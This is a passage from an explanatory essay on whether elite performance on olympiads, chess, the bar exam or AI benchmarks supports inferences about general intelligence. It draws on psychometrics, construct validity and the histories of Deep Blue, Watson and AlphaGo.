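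Some of this is probably breadth, but mathematics olympiad alumni have had longer to win prizes, because their olympiad dates from 1959 and the informatics one only from 1989. The eleven prizes are also only about one in eight of those the mathematics alumni won, and all the prizes were for science or engineering, where mathematics is useful. The 2025 version of *Finding Young Einsteins* has larger headline figures. Olympiad medallists won 10% of the most prestigious prizes, and 3 in 100 mathematics gold medallists won a major one, which is still a small minority.

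Contestants from low-income countries published 34% less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same olympiad score. Agarwal and Gaule think weaker universities and lack of money are likely reasons. They also consider whether some of these contestants may have trained harder for the competition, in which case the same score would reflect less underlying ability. They are not convinced, because rich countries have better training camps and materials. Still, knowing how much a contestant prepared helps in interpreting their score.

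### Chess is a weaker sign

Chess has perhaps the strongest reputation of any game as a test of intellect, but chess skill predicts other abilities rather poorly. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had a correlation of about 0.24 with fluid reasoning, which accounts for only 6% of the variance in skill. Its correlations with knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed were similar. The link was strongest for numerical ability (0.35) and weakest for visual and spatial ability (0.13), although people often think chess depends mainly on visualizing the board.

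At a correlation of 0.24, a player who is four standard deviations better than other players should be only about one standard deviation above them in cognitive ability. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players as a group score half a standard deviation above people who do not play. A champion is therefore very likely to be brighter than average, but winning a championship is poor evidence of general genius.

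The correlation was also lower among stronger players. Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between fluid reasoning and chess skill in unrated players and 0.14 in rated players. The narrower range of skill among rated players seems to explain only part of this drop. When a study includes only players of similar strength, the correlation falls even if the underlying relation is the same. The ratings in these studies had a standard deviation of about 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole, and the standard correction for this difference raises 0.14 to only about 0.19.

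Age might explain the difference. All the adults in the analysis had ratings and most of the children did not, so the data cannot separate the effect of strength from that of age or years of practice. One plausible explanation is that bright children learn the game faster, but later on, how much they know about chess matters more than how bright they are. Psychologists who study expertise estimate that a master knows tens of thousands of configurations of pieces, and that knowledge is of no use outside chess.

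### Whether abilities separate at the top

Spearman suspected that mental tests correlate less strongly among able people, a hypothesis known as the law of diminishing returns. If the correlation between two tasks falls from 0.5 in the general population to 0.3 among elite performers, then for someone who scores four standard deviations above the mean on one task, the expected score on the other is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean rather than 2.

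Psychologists still disagree about Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR). Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* accepts that meta-analysis has confirmed the tendency, but adds that only slightly more than half of the individual studies did so directly and that the effect does not seem strong. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied British twins aged 7 to 10. The first dimension explained more of the variance in the less able half at every age, as Spearman predicted, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

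Even a clear difference might have a mundane explanation. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) simulated test-takers whose scores suffered from low motivation, illness or trouble with the language. A child with a fever does badly on every test that day. If there are enough such children among the low scorers, the tests will correlate more strongly in that group and seem to have more in common among low scorers than among high scorers. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) also showed on four datasets that the same statistical quirk pushes two of the usual measures of the effect in opposite directions.

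The gifted children's SAT scores are evidence against a strong version of the law. The correlation of 0.55 comes from children in roughly the top 3% of general ability, and correlations are normally lower in such a selected group than in the whole population. Mathematical and verbal reasoning are evidently still related at that level. The relationship may well be modestly weaker there, so it is prudent to treat the predictions in the table above as slightly too high for elite performers.

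### Training one skill does not make people generally able

Chess skill and intelligence could be correlated because intelligent people take up chess more often and learn it better, or because chess makes people more intelligent. The second possibility would be useful to schools, and researchers have tested it in many experiments, with music and memory exercises as well as chess.

Psychologists call it near transfer when training on one task improves performance on a similar task, and far transfer when it improves performance on an only loosely related one, as when chess training improves reading. Sala and Gobet's summary of experiments with children and young adolescents appears at first to support far transfer. Children who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on cognitive and school tests.

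The benefit largely disappears in better experiments. In many studies, the comparison group carried on as usual, while the trained children had a new activity, extra attention and perhaps the expectation of becoming cleverer. Other studies gave the comparison group a different new activity. Music lessons appeared to raise scores by 0.25 standard deviations compared with groups that did nothing special, but by only 0.03 compared with groups given another activity. For training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study used the stricter comparison, and it found a gain of 0.10. One study is too little to settle the question for chess, but the result fits the pattern.

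*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, then combined the meta-analyses and added video games, games with physical exercise, and data on adults and older people. Once the analysis controlled for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, far transfer was zero for every kind of training and every age group.

In the memory experiments, trained participants improved by 0.44 standard deviations on other memory tasks, even relative to a comparison group that had its own activity. If the training had raised *g*, scores on every other test would have risen too, in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. Scores should also have risen by 0.44 on tests that load on *g* as strongly as the memory tasks, and by 0.22 on tests with half that loading. The average gain on tests of other abilities was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable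 from zero. In the one-factor model, almost all of the gain was therefore in the specific parts of the memory tasks.

People who retake an IQ test or get coaching for it improve at that type of question without improving as much at everything else. In psychologists' terms, the gains do not load on *g*. A coached score therefore overstates the person's other abilities. If two contestants earn the same olympiad medal, one after six months of preparation and the other after six years, the first probably has more general ability, because the second could rely more on specific training.

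The everyday inference from elite performance to broad ability works mainly through selection rather than training. People who learn quickly are more likely to become research mathematicians, and they would also have learned law quickly if they had studied it. The inference is about what they could learn, so someone who has spent twenty years on prime numbers may still know no law.

### What g might be

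We can predict one score from another using only their correlation, and the prediction works equally well whatever causes that correlation, as long as we apply it to the kind of people who supplied the data. For anyone else, the cause matters. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical summary of a set of scores, from psychological *g*, a real property of the mind that makes the scores correlate. Almost everyone accepts psychometric *g*, but there are at least four competing explanations for it, and only one of them includes psychological *g*.

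In the oldest account, *g* is a common cause of performance on different mental tasks. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a network that links its frontal and parietal regions. If this account is right, then apart from any narrower ability two tasks share, how well one predicts the other depends on how heavily each relies on *g*, not on how closely they resemble each other. Success on a difficult proof, if it measures *g* well, would then be enough to tell us something about performance on quite different tasks.

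The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the positive manifold does not need a common cause. If the mind has 1,000 small processes with unrelated strengths, and each test draws on a random half of them, then any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. Two tests with loadings of 0.71 would have the same correlation in Spearman's model, but Thomson's model has no general ability. There, one score predicts another only to the extent that the two tests share processes. Success in a contest that uses only a few processes is therefore little reason to expect broad ability, however difficult the contest is.

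Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by the way children develop. Separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation in mathematics. After years of this, the abilities correlate even if they were unrelated at the start. If so, a high score on one task suggests broad ability because the person's abilities developed together, and a skill practised in isolation would be much weaker evidence. The absence of far transfer counts against this account, since a boost to one ability ought to help the others, but doesn't refute it, because most training programmes are short and the effects that van der Maas describes would build up over a whole childhood.

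Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea but treats some processes as much more important than others. Nearly all demanding tests require people to keep information in mind, direct their attention and ignore distractions, and a weakness in any of these limits the result however good the person's specialised skills are. On this theory, a brilliant proof is evidence that its author has no such weakness, which would have hindered many other tasks too. It leaves open whether the author has the specialised skills those tasks also require. The theory would also explain why tests might correlate less among able people. Someone who cannot concentrate does badly at almost everything, while differences among people who concentrate well depend on what each of them is particularly good at.

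## Check whether the human inference holds for a machine

Two mental tests that correlate at 0.5 among people might correlate differently among machines, and might not even measure the same thing in them. Psychologists face a similar problem when they want to give a test to a group it wasn't designed for, and they have a procedure for dealing with it.

A construct is the unobserved quality that a test aims to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that construct. It applies to a particular reading of the score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, compare this to the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, partly because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer,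 but it is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

You can check the inference by writing down the conclusion you want to draw from the score, listing everything that must be true for it to follow, and testing the most doubtful assumptions first.

### Will it do the job, or is it intelligent?

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions that people might draw when an AI system solves olympiad problems accurately. The first, that the system can also solve the linear algebra questions in a textbook, is a claim about a criterion, which we can measure directly. The second, that the system has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning, is a claim about a construct. It needs much more evidence, because no single set of problems covers everything we mean by reasoning.

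Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the textbook claim is reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. This is too generous, since olympiad problems require no university mathematics. But anyone who doubts the claim can test it by giving the system the textbook's problems and counting the right answers, whereas a claim about reasoning has no such direct test.

Many arguments about AI rely implicitly on a construct such as intelligence. For example, someone might argue that a system proved a theorem, so it is intelligent, so it can do your job. We can observe both the proof and performance on the job, so if we can test the system on the job itself, we don't need the construct. Often we can't, because the job is too varied or the system that will do it does not exist yet. Then we need a construct to connect the theorem to the job, and evidence that the construct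 is valid for machines.

### The predictions that give a construct its meaning

Cronbach and Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions connecting it to other constructs and to things we can observe. They called this a nomological network, or network of laws. If a test measures the construct, its scores should match the network's predictions.

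They illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to predict sweaty palms, but it does not show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. To distinguish the two explanations, we need cases where they lead to different predictions. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with how tense a student seems to friends, and they should be unrelated to the student's career aims. If both predictions hold, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

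A machine's olympiad score, taken alone, is like that first correlation. It might reflect mathematical reasoning or recall of similar solutions in the training data. If it reflects reasoning, the system should do about as well on reworded problems and nearly as well on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty, and its mistakes should mostly be mathematical. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a low mark on a mathematics test has a different meaning if students fail because they misread the questions.

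By the same logic, they argue that a test is poor if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their schoolwork. Developers coach AI models far more than any school could coach its pupils, so it matters a great deal whether training that raises a model's olympiad score also improves its other work.

Validity is a matter of degree, and we can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as the tester defines it. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance two measures share, so at least 16% of the variance in the test scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that takes some creativity, then roughly 36% or more is relevant. Creativity would then account for roughly 36% to 84% of the variance. That range is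 wide, but it is more informative than calling the test "valid".

### Missing parts and irrelevant extras

The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two major threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Olympiad contestants, for example, are given their problems, so the test leaves out choosing a question worth asking, which is a large part of research.

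A test may also measure something outside the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can make a score too low or too high. A history exam with difficult wording makes poor readers look worse at history than they are, and a sight-reading test overstates the skill of a musician who has already practised the piece.

An AI model that has memorised the test questions has the musician's advantage. But models can also suffer from irrelevant difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21% required answers in a special format, which can be hard for a model to produce. People who cite AI failures should check for irrelevant difficulty as carefully as enthusiasts should check for memorisation.

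What counts as irrelevant depends on the conclusion being drawn. AI systems wrote pages of algebra for the easiest olympiad problem of 2025, which is fine for someone who only wants the problem solved but is poor evidence of creativity.

### When equal scores mean equal ability

To compare a machine with people on a human test, we need the test to relate to the construct in the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard definition:

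F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

X is the test score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability, and F is the probability distribution of the scores. The equation means that once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group does not change the score we should expect. If people and machines of equal ability tend to get different scores, the equation does not hold.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that people's scores on a 100-point test follow this rule, apart from luck on the day:

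score = 50 + 10 × ability

Ability is in standard deviations from the human average. Now suppose that a machine has memorised the answers to half of the questions, spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, and does as well on the other half as a person of the same ability would. Its expected score is

½ × 100 + ½ × (50 + 10 × ability) = 75 + 5 × ability

Memorisation therefore raises the score of a machine of average ability to 75, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average and which about one person in 160 reaches. It also makes the machine's later improvement look slower than it is, because each extra standard deviation of ability adds only 5 points instead of 10.

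Invariance can fail without any memorisation. Repeating a list of twenty digits backwards is very hard for people because they have to hold the digits in working memory. A language model has the whole list in its input, so we would learn little from its score about what the task measures in people. Quick thinking also often goes with high ability in people, but *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that small AI models typically run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

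Even perfect invariance would only justify inferring the construct from the score. Inferring a person's other abilities from the construct is a further step that depends on facts about people. A machine need not share the mental processes or childhood development that may explain the human general factor. People who take the same exam have also had broadly similar lives. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly also read a calendar and notice that a colleague is upset. Examiners don't test these abilities because nearly every candidate has them.

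A machine's abilities may still be correlated, perhaps even more closely than human abilities are, but for different reasons, such as the amount of computing used in training.

Researchers can test for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to people's scores and to machines' scores and comparing the results. But this requires a sample of machines, and it is not clear what a good one would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, many of which derive from very few originals. The method does not work at all for a single record-breaking system, because one score is not enough to show how scores rise with ability. However, researchers can do things to a model that they could never do to a person, such as giving it the same question a thousand times with the answers in a different order, or retraining it on different data.

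### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito found that it scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing exam for US lawyers. That was well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. Many people took the result as a sign that AI could soon do a lawyer's work.

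The validity theorist Michael Kane breaks an argument of this kind into four inferences, which Cook and Hatala summarise:

1. **Scoring:** the mark reflects how good the answers were.
2. **Generalisation:** the mark reflects how the test-taker would do across the whole range of similar questions.
3. **Extrapolation:** doing well on such questions reflects doing well in real life.
4. **Decision:** that level of performance justifies what we plan to do.

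A chain like this is only as strong as its weakest inference, and GPT-4's result had problems at every stage.

The main scoring problem was the percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, showed that GPT-4's rank depended heavily on who else took the exam. The 90th percentile came from a February sitting in Illinois, where many candidates were retaking the exam after failing in July.

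| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, many of them repeating the exam | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | about 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. But a group with so many people who had already failed is a poor choice for comparing GPT-4 with new lawyers.

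People's exam results generalise well. Kane (2009), who was research director of the organisation behind the exam for eight years, reports that candidates' morning and afternoon marks on its multiple-choice test are strongly related. GPT-4's essays, however, ranked well below its overall result, so its total score overstated how well it would write another essay.

Extrapolation was the weakest part of the argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in 2023 that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam is a doubtful measure of legal work even for people. *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017) criticises it for making candidates memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, while letting people become lawyers without knowing how to interview a client or negotiate with an opponent.

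Kane defends the bar exam as a way to identify people who know too little law to practise safely. He does not claim that everyone who passes will be a good lawyer, or that higher scorers will be better lawyers than lower scorers. Nobody can fully check whether passing predicts good work, because candidates who fail are not allowed to practise. So GPT-4's percentile would have been weak evidence of legal skill even if GPT-4 had been a person.

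GPT-4 took only the exam. Kane explains that most jurisdictions also require human candidates to have a suitable education and evidence of good character. Kane (2012) adds that lawyers need honesty, diligence and social skills, which the exam does not measure.

The exam also tests for the weaknesses that matter most in people, and a machine may have others. A law graduate who knows enough to pass is unlikely to make up a court case and cite it to a judge, but a test of knowledge can miss that fault in a machine. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented.

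Whether an exam result supports using a system can depend on what people want to use it for. A lawyer who asks for a first draft and checks every line can accept a fairly high error rate. A client without a lawyer can't, because they may not notice the errors.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and its mediocre essays don't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 can write. A better exam score would fix the first two inferences for these models but not the third. The criterion is how well they do legal work, and measuring that requires giving them real case files, with missing documents and clients who change their minds, and having experienced lawyers judge the results.

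### What benchmark designers check

The bar exam at least has decades of research behind it, far more than most AI benchmarks have. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, which 29 experts then examined.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept (0.78 × 0.52). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from luck. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

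Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well the model will handle large, awkward numbers.

The review stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. Its percentages are also rough, because when two experts examined the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gaps are so large that moderate coding errors would not change the overall findings much.

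Poor documentation does not prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If benchmark labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not, and the paper concludes that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may not measure distinguishable concepts.

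A benchmark's scoring format sometimes mattered more than its subject. Across reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). BBQ, a social bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

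Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities, because Desai and colleagues did not control for overall model quality, which could raise or lower scores on both. But if a company announces records in "reasoning" and "knowledge", we should hesitate to count them as evidence of two separate abilities.

### Should we stop giving human tests to AI?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits such as intelligence or personality in AI. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

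Their best example is a personality questionnaire on which people's average scores for different traits range from about 2.9 to 3.7 out of 5. Half of its statements are reversed, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for being outgoing. A model that answers "strongly agree" to everything scores 5 on each statement in one half and 1 on each in the other, for an average of 3. That is within the human range, although the model has ignored the content of every statement. This is a stronger objection than the robot's pulse because it shows how a human-looking score can arise without the human trait.

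They also doubt that benchmarks measure general intelligence. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a developer trains a model further on legal questions, its average score may rise, but it would be absurd to say its general intelligence has risen too. Agreement between a new "intelligence" benchmark and older ones is also weak evidence, since all of them might simply reflect how much computing went into training.

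Wang and colleagues argue for adapting psychometrics to AI. People use general-purpose systems for tasks nobody foresaw, so the systems can't be tested on every task in advance. If a few constructs explained how AI systems perform, we could measure those constructs and predict performance on untested tasks. For example, a system that was good at clinical reasoning, communication and problem-solving could be expected to make a good medical assistant, even in areas of medicine that do not exist yet.

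The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues concede that human tests may be neither reliable nor valid for AI, and that reordering the questions can substantially change a model's answers. They want to borrow the methods of psychometrics and develop new tests where necessary. Sühr and colleagues accept that those methods could be a good basis for AI tests. They also concede that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and that comparing models with people on the same test can be informative.

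Researchers still disagree about how much to expect from constructs in machines. Wang and colleagues assume, as behavioural scientists commonly do about people, that a fairly small number of constructs can explain a wide range of behaviour. Sühr and colleagues want evidence before anyone applies a human construct to AI, and they leave open whether the useful constructs will resemble ours. Sühr and colleagues have the better argument on this point. Wang and colleagues write that we could "confidently predict" the medical assistant's performance without testing it on specific tasks, but researchers would first have to establish whether such predictions come true.

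A machine's result on a human test is still informative. An olympiad medal means that the system solved olympiad problems, and a bar exam pass means that it answered many legal questions correctly. These results show what the system can do, whether or not it has anything like human intelligence. But we can't assume that everything else we would infer about a person with the same score is also true of the system.

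## Find out whether the system or only its method is general

A narrow system and a general one can get the same score on a famous task. A success may support the system claim, about what else the trained system can do, or only the method claim, about what else its technique can be used to build. To tell which, we need to know how the developers got the result. The pioneers of AI paid little attention to this difference when they chose chess as a goal, because they expected that only something close to a human mind could win.

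### Why people expected a chess champion to be intelligent

In 1958 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In a 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

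Simon and Newell knew that most important problems are unlike chess. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, they said, "is searching for words, not numbers", and has no formula for a good policy. They were already inferring general ability from success on a prestigious task when they based their optimism on a program that could discover proofs of theorems and a few others that played draughts or composed music.

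The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. A computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved a new theorem in 1996, although its importance is debatable. Neither success brought the wide range of abilities that Simon and Newell had expected. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

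The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He expected a program that good to be generally intelligent, and thought it might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis judged that events had "thoroughly disproved" this prediction. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is. Davis was writing after Deep Blue's first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Kasparov won that match by finding the machine's weaknesses, but lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

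### How Deep Blue chose a move

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains the design of Deep Blue. The machine could take its opening moves from a library that grandmasters had helped choose. After the opening, it worked roughly as follows.

1. It listed the legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. It usually looked about 12 single moves ahead, and up to about 40 along lines where one side had little choice.
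2. If a line ended in the middle of an exchange of pieces, it kept following the captures until the position was quiet. Otherwise it might have counted a captured pawn as a gain and missed that the opponent was about to take its queen.
3. It gave each final position a score. The simplest scoring rule counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Deep Blue also scored many features of the position, with weights that its programmers had set.
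4. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would pick the move that was best for itself. This procedure is called minimax.

Suppose Deep Blue is choosing between a knight move and taking a pawn with its queen. After the knight move, the opponent's two replies lead to scores of 0 and +0.5. The opponent will choose 0, so the knight move is worth 0. After the queen takes the pawn, one reply captures the queen, for a score of 1 − 9 = −8. Deep Blue therefore plays the knight move. It doesn't need to examine any other reply to the queen move, because this one already makes it worse than the knight move.

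With this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, a program that examines the best moves first needs to look at only about the square root of the number of positions that plain minimax would. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move, at 200 million a second. Without pruning, the same search could have required up to 40 billion times as many positions and taken about 250,000 years.

Hsu, who designed the chips, writes that Deep Blue lost in 1996 partly because of gaps in its chess knowledge, so for the rematch the team put more knowledge on the 480 chess chips and made speed a secondary goal. The team also adjusted the weights between games in 1997. Some of what looked like the machine's judgment therefore came from its programmers and the grandmasters who advised them.

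Very little of this could help with a sick-leave policy, which has no list of legal moves, no opponent who takes turns and no agreed score. The move generator and the scoring rules were useless outside chess. Minimax works for other two-player games in which both sides can see everything, but someone has to write new scoring rules for each. IBM's *Deep Blue* says that the machine's parallel architecture was also used in financial modelling, data mining and drug research. That may well be true, but those fields reused a way to run many calculations at once, not any of Deep Blue's knowledge or abilities.

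McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the reason commentators often gave at the time, that it only searched blindly through moves, because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster's brain may compare the position with 10,000 remembered ones, which would look just as blind if we could watch it happen. McDermott's view seems right, and it makes the mechanism worth studying as evidence of how narrow the ability is. Brute-force search is a perfectly good way to play chess, but it suggests that the ability will not extend far beyond chess.

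### What chess did to AI research

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) argues that the choice of chess as a milestone also influenced which methods researchers developed. Drosophila is the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod made the comparison in 1965 to justify using expensive computer time to play chess.

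Newell and Simon had wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, as a model of human thought. Chess players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. But minimax was easy to program, and it played better with every faster computer. Chess ratings made the progress visible, tournaments brought publicity, and from 1980 a $100,000 prize was offered for beating the world champion. After a minimax program won the first US computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned more selective, human-like approaches. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

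Ensmenger's history makes a good case that a famous milestone can become less informative once people compete to reach it. If a narrow method is the easiest way to win, the winner will probably use it, even if the people who chose the milestone hoped for something broader. It is hard to know, though, what AI researchers would have discovered with another goal, and plenty of them worked on other things.

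### Watson answered questions about everything

IBM's next famous machine, Watson, seemed much less narrow. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues cover history, science, pop songs and puns. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one with many tests of the evidence, and combined the scores using weights learned from old quiz questions. It buzzed only if the best answer's combined score was high enough. Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher who had worked on Deep Blue, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that Watson learned from sources such as Wikipedia and that IBM later applied it to business tasks such as analysing radiology images.

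Watson's medical products were disappointing. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent more than $60 million on a Watson project that never went into regular clinical use, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health business. The quiz covered a vast range of subjects but only one kind of task, which was giving a short answer that someone already knew and had probably written down. A cancer patient's doctor has to combine incomplete notes, test results and the patient's wishes, often with no agreed right answer to learn from. IBM also had to build new products for hospitals, which had less in common with the quiz system than the shared name suggested. The win was decent evidence that the method could find facts in text, but not that it could treat patients.

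### AlphaGo's method spread, but AlphaGo played only Go

Chess programmers could write a rough rule for which side is ahead. Go programmers could not do this nearly as well, and Go has far more possible moves. Chess has 400 possible positions after each side has moved once, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*. A Go board has 361 points, so the equivalent number is 361 × 360, or about 130,000. When Ensmenger wrote in 2011, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, and some researchers hoped Go would force the field to find more general methods.

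In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. Its search focused mainly on the suggested moves. The networks learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo thus learned the part of the program that Deep Blue's team had to write by hand.

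This made it much easier to apply the method to other tasks. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without human games. Two years later, MuZero did not need the rules for its planning, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves, and it also mastered dozens of Atari video games. AlphaProof, which won silver at the 2024 olympiad, came from the same line of research. But developers trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaGo itself was as limited to Go as Deep Blue was to chess.

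The method had limits too. AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, which was possible because a computer can play a game in seconds and determine for certain who won. The same approach doesn't work for writing a sick-leave policy, because nobody can try out millions of policies. Sceptics who said in 2016 that AlphaGo could only play Go were right, as were enthusiasts who said its method would be useful elsewhere, but the method alone did not produce a good office worker. Language models eventually did office work, although their developers later borrowed the idea of learning from automatically checked attempts.

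### One model, many tasks

A language model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem with the same trained network, and the user only has to type a different request. It is therefore general in a way AlphaZero was not, even if it does some of those tasks badly.

| System | What the finished system could do | What developers had to do for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Play chess | Write new rules and scores, for similar games only |
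| Watson (2011) | Answer quiz clues | Build largely new products |
| AlphaZero | Play one board game per trained network | Supply the rules and train again |
| MuZero | Play one game per trained network | Supply a game to practise on and train again |
| Language model | Do many tasks involving text, code or images | Often nothing, sometimes add tools or training |

But a general system can be very uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on a set of simple puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. The model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the puzzles, had argued years earlier that results like the proof are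 the wrong thing to look at.

### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill on a known task, with either unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge. A high score then tells us what the developers paid for, and hardly anything about how the system would cope with something new. Deep Blue's team bought much of its skill with built-in knowledge, and AlphaZero's with practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical details, the measure is roughly

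intelligence ≈ (skill reached × unfamiliarity of the tasks) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

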